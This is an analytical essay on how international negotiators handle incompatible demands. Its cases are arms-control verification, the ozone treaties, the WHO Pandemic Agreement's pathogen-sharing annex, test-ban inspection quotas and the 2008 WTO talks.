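| December 1987 | The two sides sign the treaty | |
| July 1991 | | The United States and three allies propose weaker inspections |

In March 1987 the United States proposed a plan to verify missile cuts that would have stationed American officials permanently in the Soviet Union and Soviet officials in the United States. It was probably the most sweeping proposal that any government had made in arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. A round-by-round history in the CIA's declassified files lists it with an American draft treaty of 4 March, and dates the Soviet draft to 27 April. The Soviet side surprised the Americans by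 accepting the principle of inspection at any time and place, according to History News Network. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) show that Moscow then made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections.

In August the United States sharply reduced its demand for inspections in both countries and in Western Europe. The State Department denied that this was a softening. Other officials explained that the earlier plan would have let Soviet inspectors spy on Western facilities unrelated to the missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported. The same risk had existed in March, but it had mattered less while the Americans expected the Soviets to refuse.

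Besides Moscow's acceptance, the terms of the treaty had changed. The March draft would have let each side keep some missiles, but by August both had agreed to eliminate them all. A total ban is easier to check because a single missile is evidence of a violation, so inspectors do not have to count. In a statement on 14 September, President Ronald Reagan presented the new draft as a "logical progression" from a text that reduced the missiles to one that abolished them (Reagan Library, 1987). The move to a total ban and the fear of spying both favoured fewer inspections, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. The final treaty allowed inspections at listed sites and permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country, but no searches of suspected sites elsewhere.

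Washington took much longer to retreat on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union at first objected that the 1984 proposal covered government sites, which in a state-run economy meant almost everything, but exempted private American companies. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that by November 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in principle and had admitted for the first time that it possessed chemical weapons. That December, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described a planned treaty under which inspectors could visit a suspected site within 48 hours of a request and the host country could not refuse.

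Western governments then had to consider what such visits would mean at their own laboratories and bases. Britain held practice inspections at some of its military sites to find out what a visitor could learn. Cooper (1990), a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that the scope of such inspections was still a particular difficulty three years after Moscow had accepted them. In July 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed a system that gave the inspected country more time and more control over access. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept inspections on request but lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment.

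In both cases the United States had proposed a rule without settling whether it could accept that rule itself. The intelligence agencies, the military and private companies had little reason to object until Moscow accepted. A government that wants to know its own limits before talks begin could try out the inspections at home, as Britain did.

### Counting concessions

Most of this evidence comes from single cases, often described by people who took part in them. Some researchers have instead tried to measure how delegations respond to each other over many sessions. Lloyd Jensen collected data on the concessions and retractions that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 23 rounds of strategic arms talks from 1969 to 1979. Stoll and McAndrew (1986), in *Negotiating Strategic Arms Control, 1969-1979*, used his data to compare two patterns. In cooperative reciprocity, a government answers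 a concession with a concession and toughness with toughness. In inverse reciprocity, it takes advantage of a generous opponent and yields to a stubborn one. They wrote three computer models of each pattern, and the cooperative models predicted the two governments' behaviour more often.

Druckman found a pattern closer to the opposite in the talks on Spanish bases. Coders sorted the statements made in 22 sessions into categories, partly following Charles Walcott and Terrence Hopmann's system. They counted threats, accusations, retractions and firm commitments as "hard", and promises, accommodations, new initiatives and praise as "soft". When one delegation was harder, the other tended to be softer (a correlation of −0.59).

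A large gap between the two delegations' shares of hard statements was also a warning sign. It averaged 40 percentage points in the session before a crisis, 31 before a stable session and 9 before a breakthrough. The Americans were typically softer than the Spanish, until the Americans hardened too and the talks stalled. A government may thus offer more than it gets for a while and then stop. The other side could easily mistake the halt for a red line when it is a reaction to unequal treatment.

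These results are suggestive at best. Druckman studied one negotiation and himself classified seven of its sessions as crises and four as breakthroughs. The coders were American and knew which country was speaking. The correlation between the gap and a crisis in the next session was 0.45, so the gap accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The gap was also the only one of five possible predictors to reach statistical significance at the usual threshold. If the five were independent and none had any real effect, at least one would reach it by chance about 23% of the time.

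In a study that Druckman cites, Hopmann and Theresa Smith found that hard and soft bargaining in the test-ban talks varied with international tension. Two delegations may therefore soften at the same time because relations have improved, without either responding to the other. This could account for some of the reciprocity in the strategic arms data.

Counting statements also doesn't show whether a limit is real or just posturing. The Spanish delegation sounded toughest in the last rounds, when its government had not decided what it wanted. Better data are hard to get because, as Meerts notes, diplomats seldom let researchers watch real negotiations and tend to leave out their own mistakes when they describe the talks later.

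## How compromises are built: trades, exceptions and points left for later

When governments know roughly what the others want, they can often do better than meeting halfway on every point. Suppose government A controls air routes and government B controls fishing grounds, but each cares more about what the other has. Out of 100 points, A gives 70 to fishing and 30 to air routes, and B does the reverse. With no deal, each has 30 points. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points, 35 for half of the issue it cares about more and 15 for half of the other. If they swap the two outright, each gets 70.

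The swap works because the two governments rank the issues differently. If both gave 70 points to fishing, their combined score would be 100 however they divided the issues, and one could gain only if the other lost.

### Adding and removing issues

In talks on air routes alone, A would give up 30 points and receive nothing. Adding fishing creates a zone of possible agreement, as adding wine did in the beef talks. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analysed such moves and found that adding an issue can also shrink or destroy a zone. Suppose A demands that the treaty recognise its claim to an island, which would gain A 20 points and lose B 50. Without the island, the swap leaves each government 40 points better off than no deal. With it, A would be 60 points better off and B 10 points worse off, so B refuses. If A drops the demand, the deal is possible again.

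A strong government can also bring another issue into the talks as a threat. If A buys most of B's gas, it can threaten to stop buying unless B opens its fishing grounds to A's boats without getting anything in return. B may agree and end up worse off than before A mentioned gas.

Adding parties can also make a deal possible. Sebenius gives the example of a business whose future value is uncertain and whose only possible buyer dislikes risk more than the owner does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the business is worth $100 million on average. The owner would sell for $90 million to be rid of the risk, but the buyer would pay only $80 million. If the buyer brings in three identical partners and each takes a quarter, each bears much less risk, and the four together would pay up to $95 million. States can share a risky commitment in the same way. But Sebenius warns that extra issues and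 parties also bring complexity, costs and unforeseen connections.

Negotiators who trade across issues usually adopt the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. State A can then offer its air routes provisionally and withdraw the offer if State B refuses to compromise on fishing. Without the rule, B could accept the air routes and then reopen the argument about fishing. But the rule also lets one unresolved issue hold up all the others.

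The UN talks on the law of the sea lasted from 1973 to 1982. In a 1991 article quoted in a blog post, *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), Sebenius blamed their length on nearly universal participation, decisions by consensus, a comprehensive agenda and the plan for a single package deal. Delegations had finished the navigation rules by 1977, but these stayed open for another five years along with the rest of the package. President Reagan then refused to sign the treaty because of its chapter on deep seabed mining, but announced in 1983 that the United States would follow the rules on traditional uses of the sea anyway. The United States therefore kept most of what it had gained without making the concessions required in return.

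### Limits that compensation does not move

If A's parliament will not give up more than half of the air routes, whatever B offers, the best equal deal falls from 70 points each back to 50.

A government may turn down a generous offer because the people who would lose from its concession are not those who would receive the compensation. For example, beef farmers who would lose from a deal gain nothing if the other side's concession is on wine. The government can sometimes fix this by compensating the losers itself. It may also turn down an offer because the compensation would come later than the concession, so the other side could take the concession and never provide the compensation. This is much of the problem in the pandemic talks described below.

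Other limits concern who has authority over a country's laws rather than money, and careful drafting can sometimes help with these. The Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO) states that nothing in it lets the WHO's secretariat order a country to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports. The clause was easy to accept because it took away no power that the secretariat had.

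### Ozone: from a promise to cooperate to a phase-out

In many treaty negotiations, some governments would lose on almost every issue, and the others have little to trade with them. Negotiators can then exempt a government from a rule, give it more time, pay it, or leave the rule to a later text. Governments used all four between 1985 and 1990 in negotiations to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The main threat was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

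| Agreement | What governments accepted | How they made it easier to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Joint research and "appropriate measures" | No limit on any chemical |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A freeze on five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998; a freeze on three halons, used in fire extinguishers | Ten extra years for developing countries that used little; narrow exceptions for others |
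| London revisions, 1990 | An end to CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000 | The ten extra years remained, and a new fund paid developing countries' extra costs |

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves specific obligations to later protocols or annexes. The governments had also wanted it to include controls on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which the United States had already introduced at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted it little because its factories had spare capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done, and they could not agree. They signed the convention without controls and asked the UN Environment Programme to reopen talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987.

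In those talks the Americans at first sought an eventual cut of about 95%, while the Europeans were thinking of a freeze or a small reduction. They settled on a 50% cut. They also disagreed about whether to limit production or consumption, and the protocol limits both. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target simply by buying from abroad. The limits apply to the total of the five CFCs, each weighted by how much damage it does. So Japan, whose electronics industry needed one of them as a solvent, could keep using it by cutting the others faster.

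Some exceptions served a single government without naming it. A country could add the output of factories already under construction to its 1986 baseline if its five-year plan included them, which suited the Soviet Union. The European Community's members could meet their consumption limits jointly.

The transition period was for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. They could wait ten years before following the schedule, and could increase their use to 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime. This did not satisfy China or India, which both planned to produce many more refrigerators and stayed out of the treaty. Their populations were so large that even 0.3 kilograms per person would have undone much of the reduction elsewhere.

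In London the industrial countries offered a side payment in the form of a fund, with $160 million for the first three years, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals. The total would rise to $240 million if China and India joined, which they did in 1991 and 1992. The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared similar demands over climate change. It accepted a text stating that the fund would not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues. Developing countries obtained a clause recognising that their ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received.

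### Why the ozone rules became strict

Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This made the danger vivid, but researchers obtained convincing evidence that CFCs caused the hole only as the negotiators were finishing in Montreal. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) judged the evidence available in 1987 less compelling than the evidence for global warming in 2010. Scientific proof therefore explains the London phase-out better than it explains the Montreal cuts.

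Interests at home mattered at least as much. The Foreign Service Journal describes how Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, used a workshop in Virginia to help persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real and that an international agreement was worth pursuing. Large producers also expected they could sell substitutes. American officials estimated that the cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost it, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

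The protocol also made it easy to tighten the rules and gave countries a reason to join. Its members must review the science at least every four years. They can speed up the cuts for a listed chemical by a qualified majority vote, which binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. Members also had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, so countries that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers.

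The Vienna Convention itself contributed a forum, a research programme and a date for the next talks. It probably contributed little more, because governments used the same design for climate change in 1992 with weaker results. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries, but US ratification was never a realistic prospect. Leaving rules for later worked for ozone because the governments that had to make the first cuts soon came to want them, and could pay the others to follow.

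### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. WHO's *World Health Assembly Special Session Wrap Up* (2021) gives May 2024 as the date for submitting a result to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body. The members missed that date and took another year.

The pandemic agreement talks involved a trade across issues. The United States and the EU sought ambitious duties to watch for new diseases, which African governments resisted as unaffordable and unfair, according to GHTC's *Pandemic Agreement Briefer* (2025). Developing countries wanted a system under which those who share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens receive some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), negotiators agreed first on a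 framework for this system, including a fixed share of production, and then on prevention. They settled the transfer of technology to poorer countries last, after a final session of more than 24 hours. Some governments wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed".

A committee of the Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none on 19 May 2025. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

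The main trade is in Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025). States will share pathogens quickly and, "on an equal footing", share the benefits. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer must aim to make 20% of its output available to the WHO as it is produced, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The article leaves the terms of access, the definition of the pathogens covered and the legal nature of the system to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS).

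The governments had fixed the percentage, but the word "participating" left open which companies would owe it. The WHO can expect 10% of world vaccine production if the companies that make half the world's vaccines take part, but very little if few companies do. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also lets states choose how to cover private companies.

The annex was due in May 2026. On 22 May the Assembly extended the talks by a year, with the option of an earlier special session, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The WHO was responding to a new Ebola outbreak at the time, but that did not break the deadlock. Until the Assembly adopts the annex, no state can sign the agreement, which also needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

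### Contracts, anonymous access and guaranteed benefits

Most developing countries want anyone who uses the shared material to register and sign a standard contract with the WHO first. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025. These countries remember that during the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while poorer countries waited. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Indonesia's delegate, speaking for a group of developing countries, as saying there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

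According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, the EU, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea have resisted such contracts for all users and pressed for rapid, in some versions anonymous, access. They argue that the conditions would slow research just when speed matters. In January 2020, vaccine developers could start work at once after Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database. Developing countries reply that if users are anonymous, nobody can know which company owes what.

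Accounts differ on how far the EU opposes contracts. Cullinan reports that it opposes the standard contracts and that its chief negotiator criticises a "transactional approach". According to Buder, both models now under discussion, one from the EU and one from the African countries, include legally binding contracts. Both accounts could be right if the dispute is about the timing and detail of the contracts. Under the African model, countries or regions keep control of the material, and a manufacturer signs a contract before it gets access. The EU would combine existing databases and laboratories under common rules, with different conditions for different users. It does not want the full obligations to apply to a researcher who may never sell anything. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to negotiate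 the rest with each company.

The timing matters because a country cannot take back a genetic sequence once it is public, and a company that already has the sequence has less reason to promise vaccines in return. James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposes leaving the data open and requiring companies to sign a contract before selling products in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' position, replies that a company approached years later "can just say no", as quoted in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) (despite the headline, the treaty had not yet been signed). Love's plan would give companies a strong reason to sign only if the EU and other large markets enforced it.

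The guaranteed benefits are also incomplete. The 20% share applies only in a declared pandemic emergency. Developing countries also want supplies during smaller international emergencies, licences to produce vaccines themselves, and payments tied to companies' revenue from the material. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026), a report for the Third World Network, describes how this affected the September round. Many governments, mainly in developed countries, wanted states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. A delegate from a developing country answered that without contracts and benefits at an early stage, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. Most developed countries also wanted the definition of such pathogens to begin with "including", which would leave the list open, while many developing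 countries wanted "comprised of", which would close it. A longer list obliges countries to share more, so its value to each side depends on the benefits given in return.

Both camps have reason to worry about what happens without an annex. The United States has left the WHO and is making its own agreements with individual countries, including some that exchange pathogen data for health aid. Each such agreement gives one government a definite benefit now but weakens the developing countries' joint bargaining position. Companies may also find sequences elsewhere. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged in November that this was a common argument but said that finding data somewhere "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" under agreed rules (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

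The two-week November meeting ended without an annex. The negotiators reported "significant progress" on sharing benefits within a legally binding system, on access to pathogens and on the roles of laboratories and other partners, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They announced no settlement of the dispute over contracts and scheduled three more sessions, for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the target of May 2027.

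Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original talks and returned in November to co-chair these, favours something like the ozone approach. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she argues that a less ambitious text is better than none, "because after that, we can build on that." In Montreal, however, the industrial countries took the first step by cutting their own use and giving poorer countries a ten-year delay. A modest PABS annex could instead place the first obligation on poorer countries, requiring them to share pathogens at once while leaving most of the benefits for later.

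It makes sense for developing countries that nobody can sign the Pandemic Agreement without the annex. The Vienna Convention could take effect without a protocol because it required little of its parties. If the Pandemic Agreement had entered into force on its own, developing countries would have taken on duties to prevent and detect outbreaks before they had secured the vaccines. Tying the agreement to the annex preserves their leverage, but it delays everything else in the agreement, including the parts that nobody disputes.

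### Depth against participation

A less ambitious text attracts more members, and they are more likely to comply with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that good compliance is therefore a poor measure of a treaty's success. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments although others rarely punish them for breaches. The Chayeses concluded that violations come mainly from unclear wording, limited capacity and the time needed to adapt, so transparency and helping states comply do more good than sanctions.

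Downs and colleagues thought states' record of compliance might reflect which treaties they choose to sign. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty requires larger sacrifices, so a state gains more by cheating and the others need a stronger threat to prevent it. Governments that cannot make such threats sign shallow treaties, which they then keep.

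Suppose ten countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Under one treaty, each promises to cut 2 units and all comply, which removes 20 units. Under another, each promises to cut 40 units but three cut nothing, which removes 280 units with only 70% compliance. The first treaty has achieved nothing, despite perfect compliance, if each country's emissions would have fallen by 2 units anyway.

The British think tank Policy Exchange complained in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that the United Kingdom and Australia met their Kyoto targets "with little effort and a lot of luck", while Canada and New Zealand greatly increased their emissions without consequences. Governments could also comply with parts of the Pandemic Agreement while changing very little, because several of its articles tell them to act "as appropriate" and subject to their own laws and resources.

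The Chayeses' side can cite the Montreal Protocol, which was deep by the time of the London revisions and which governments have largely kept. When Russia and several of its neighbours admitted in 1995 that they would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs, the other members gave them a timetable and international funding, and Russia stopped production in 2000. But the members also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, which supports the advocates of enforcement too. The protocol may also have been shallower at first than it looked. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFC emissions substantially before its limits took effect, in a pattern that fitted their own interests.

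Nobody can observe what governments would have done without a treaty, so estimates of a treaty's depth are uncertain. Compliance is easier to measure, which may be one reason researchers have relied on it. Sebenius criticised a similar habit in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, arguing that studies which treat cooperation as a yes-or-no matter overlook how the parties divide the gains and how much more they could have achieved.

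Another reply is that governments may not have to choose between depth and participation. Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the conflict arises when all members must accept the same level of obligation, because each reluctant newcomer then lowers the level for everyone. If obligations can differ, a new member can join on easier terms without weakening the others' obligations. The ozone treaties did this with the ten-year delay and the fund. This is harder when easier terms for one member undermine everyone else's efforts, for example if companies can move to the country with the weakest rules, or if rivals will disarm only in step with each other.

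## What happens when red lines do not meet

Some talks stall even though every delegation says it wants an agreement. Their red lines may be truly incompatible, which leaves the zone of possible agreement empty. Or an acceptable deal may exist that governments have not found because they hide their limits. Delegations often can't tell which problem they have, since both look like a refusal. The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958–63 are a useful case because many of the American records are now open.

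### Twenty inspections or three

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were the only countries with nuclear weapons, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was pushing all three towards a test ban. They opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October and soon stopped testing. Fallout reveals a test in the atmosphere, but an underground test produces a tremor that can resemble a small earthquake. The summer before the talks, scientists from both blocs had concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes their report as ambiguous about who would staff the posts and how the international body in charge would decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

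The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection, which the United States would not accept. Waldegrave (1989), in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, recounts that in early 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a small annual quota of inspections that nobody could veto. Khrushchev took up the idea, and the argument shifted from the veto to the number of inspections. Four years later, in *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, Macmillan recalled casually mentioning figures from twelve down to three, which Khrushchev had treated ever since as a British proposal.

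| Date | Yearly inspections sought by the United States and Britain | Yearly inspections offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None needed for a partial ban | None |

The two sides chose their numbers of inspections by different reasoning. American officials wanted to inspect a fifth of the tremors they could not identify, so the number they asked for depended on how many earthquakes the Soviet Union had. From late 1958 they used an Air Force estimate that was far too high. Soviet scientists rightly objected, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. Better research then allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections.

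Khrushchev argued that the mere possibility of a visit would deter cheating, so he did not tie his figure to earthquakes. He also suspected that the West wanted more visits to spy. In late 1961, after both sides had resumed testing, he withdrew his offer of three visits. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962 after 353 meetings, according to TIME.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, met Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York on 30 October and 7 November. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, because he believed Dean had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned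 was eight to ten.

The American version appears in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*, a statement by William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency. According to Foster, Dean mentioned "a small number" of inspections on 30 October but gave no figure. On 7 November he said eight to ten, and a Soviet diplomat checked that figure with Dean's aide after the meeting. But Foster conceded there might have been a misunderstanding.

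The misunderstanding could have arisen in at least two ways. Soviet officials had themselves offered three inspections, so they may have taken "a small number" to mean three. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had also told Kuznetsov that only two of the eight to ten inspections needed to be in areas without earthquakes, and someone may have reported the two without the rest. Soviet officials also cited Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Rusk recorded a claim from Moscow that Wiesner had said two or three inspections would be enough. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders, had passed the claim to Rusk.

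Whatever its origin, the misunderstanding made the Soviet figure harder to change. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Khrushchev, who had already persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections, felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit at home. In April 1963 he accepted Kennedy's explanation that it had been "an honest misunderstanding", but he did not raise his offer.

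### Looking for a number in between

Foster met Soviet envoys ten times in January 1963. Kennedy had authorised him to settle for five inspections, but the envoys would discuss only two or three. The Americans also wanted to know what inspectors would be allowed to do before they agreed on a number, while the Soviet Union wanted the number first.

The American preference made sense because one thorough inspection could be worth several superficial ones. James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the State Department, told ADST, an oral history project, that generous access would have made a lower number of inspections easier to defend in the Senate. He doubted that three would pass but thought five might. The Soviet Union had reason to resist because it would have had to describe access to its territory without knowing how often it would have to grant it.

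Macmillan's letter gives a rough idea of how likely inspections were to catch a secret test. He assumed about 25 unidentified tremors a year. If one of them were a test and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would find it 28% of the time, five 20% and three 12%. A country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. If five of the 25 tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 84% with seven inspections, 71% with five and 50% with three. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a test when they visit the site.

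In February the United States lowered its demand to seven. Foster privately told the head of the CIA that six would be acceptable and that he had hinted to Kuznetsov that the American figure could change, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

Macmillan suggested aiming for about five inspections and letting unused ones carry over to later years. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy liked the idea of a quota covering several years but did not want to fix a number before the other arrangements. The joint letter that ambassadors delivered to Khrushchev on 24 April therefore proposed a quota "to cover a period of several years" without giving a total. The letter's full text is in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

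The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963) gave a more precise version, relaying a Reuters report that the West had offered a total number of inspections spread over seven years, believed to be 30, or slightly more than four a year. The State Department replied that the ambassadors had not discussed numbers with Khrushchev. Officials may have considered such a total privately, but the letter does not mention 30 inspections or seven years.

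In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Wiesner told Kennedy that the test ban talks had reached "a complete impasse", with the Soviets offering three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asking for seven. The Americans had considered falling back to five or six, but Wiesner saw no evidence that Moscow would accept this. He wrote that Khrushchev might not want a ban, might be driving a hard bargain, or might be unable to go above three for political reasons.

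Wiesner proposed using geography to resolve the dispute over the number of inspections. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. The United States could accept 15 inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union over five years, Khrushchev's three a year, and add ten for the Kuriles alone. Yearly limits of four for the national quota and three for the Kuriles would allow up to seven inspections in one year. Khrushchev could have told his colleagues that the national quota was still three a year, and Kennedy could have told the Senate that seven inspections in a year remained possible.

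Wiesner sent a longer version to Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy to Moscow, on 19 June. On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing his offer of inspections.

### The treaty that needed no inspections

In the same speech, Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so a treaty that left out underground tests needed no inspections. The West had offered versions of this treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected them all.

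The terms had changed little since 1962, so the treaty must have become more attractive to Moscow. By then, both the Soviet Union and the United States had completed large series of atmospheric tests. The CIA thought that Khrushchev also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, put pressure on China and improve relations in Europe. In Washington, 34 senators had proposed a resolution in late May urging a partial ban, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

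Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, first raised a comprehensive ban and offered safeguards against spying, but Khrushchev would not consider any inspections. The negotiators then turned to the partial ban, using an Anglo-American draft from the previous August. The Soviet draft would have made the treaty depend on France, which was testing its own weapons and opposed any ban, but the Soviets dropped this condition. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in return for one allowing withdrawal from the treaty.

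The three governments initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, ten days after the talks opened, though the JFK Library counts 12 days of negotiation. The Senate approved it 80 to 19.

### Whether a comprehensive ban was possible

The speed of the Moscow talks shows that inspections had been the main obstacle, but it doesn't show whether a better compromise on them would have worked. Some participants thought five inspections a year was the natural place to settle. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* concludes that neither leader apparently felt politically secure enough to propose that number. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress.

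A compromise on five inspections would have left other disputes unresolved. The United States wanted seven automatic earthquake-monitoring stations on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three, although Wiesner thought the stations mattered little. Inspection procedures were a more serious problem, because the Americans planned elaborate visits and the Soviet Union had shown little willingness to allow them. Burr and Montford think that such problems would have prevented an agreement even if the two sides had compromised on numbers.

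Khrushchev's memoirs give another reason for doubt. He wrote that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If this was his main concern, limiting the number of visits would have helped only a little, since even one could reveal the weakness. But he had offered three, so he either thought the risk manageable at that number or never expected to have to allow the visits. Inspections of AI computing centres could also reveal more than whether a country was keeping its promises.

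By July 1963 the American and Soviet red lines on a comprehensive test ban were probably incompatible. The evidence for the previous winter is less clear, because Khrushchev was then offering inspections and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five. Nobody has shown that Khrushchev would have accepted more than three, even for a quota confined to remote islands.

### Nine days in Geneva

World Trade Organization (WTO) talks in July 2008 also appeared to fail over a number. The WTO's members had launched the Doha Round in 2001 to reduce tariffs and farm subsidies, and were negotiating all the subjects as a single package. More than 30 ministers gathered in Geneva on 21 July, but seven delegations did most of the bargaining: the United States, the EU, India, Brazil, China, Japan and Australia.

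The dispute was over the "special safeguard mechanism", which would have let developing countries temporarily raise duties on a farm product if imports surged or prices fell. Each WTO member has promised not to raise its tariff on a product above a ceiling, and the Doha Round would have lowered these ceilings. The draft already allowed extra duties once imports passed 110% of their average over the previous three years, as long as the total duty stayed within the old ceiling. Ministers disagreed about how large a surge should be before a country could go above that ceiling.

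| Proposal | Imports needed before a duty could exceed the old ceiling, compared with the three-year average |
|---|---|
| Compromise package, 25 July 2008 | 140% |
| India and its allies, July 2008 | 110%, or 115% in some reports |
| Chair's draft, December 2008 | 120% for a smaller extra duty, 140% for a larger one |

Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, put the 140% trigger in the July package, and Susan Schwab, the American trade representative, supported it. Kamal Nath, India's commerce minister, refused. China backed India, as did the G33, a group of more than 40 developing countries concerned about their small farmers. Nath argued that a 40% surge in imports could ruin farmers before the government was allowed to protect them. Exporters, including developing countries such as Uruguay and Paraguay, feared that a low trigger would let importers block ordinary growth in trade.

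The exporters' concern was reasonable. If imports grow by a steady 5% a year, each year's total is about 110% of the average for the previous three years, so a 110% trigger could apply every year without a surge. A 115% trigger corresponds to steady growth of a little over 7%, and a 140% trigger to about 19%. But India's concern was reasonable too, because a country that normally imports 100,000 tonnes would have to absorb another 40,000 before it could use the stronger protection.

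Lamy and the EU looked for other designs. By several accounts, the United States rejected one that would have replaced the fixed trigger with a test of whether imports were harming farmers. The talks ended on 29 July.

### Whether the safeguard caused the collapse

Lamy reported that ministers had converged on 18 of 20 topics but could not agree on the 19th, the safeguard. This suggests that a disagreement over one percentage blocked a package he estimated would save more than $130 billion a year in tariffs.

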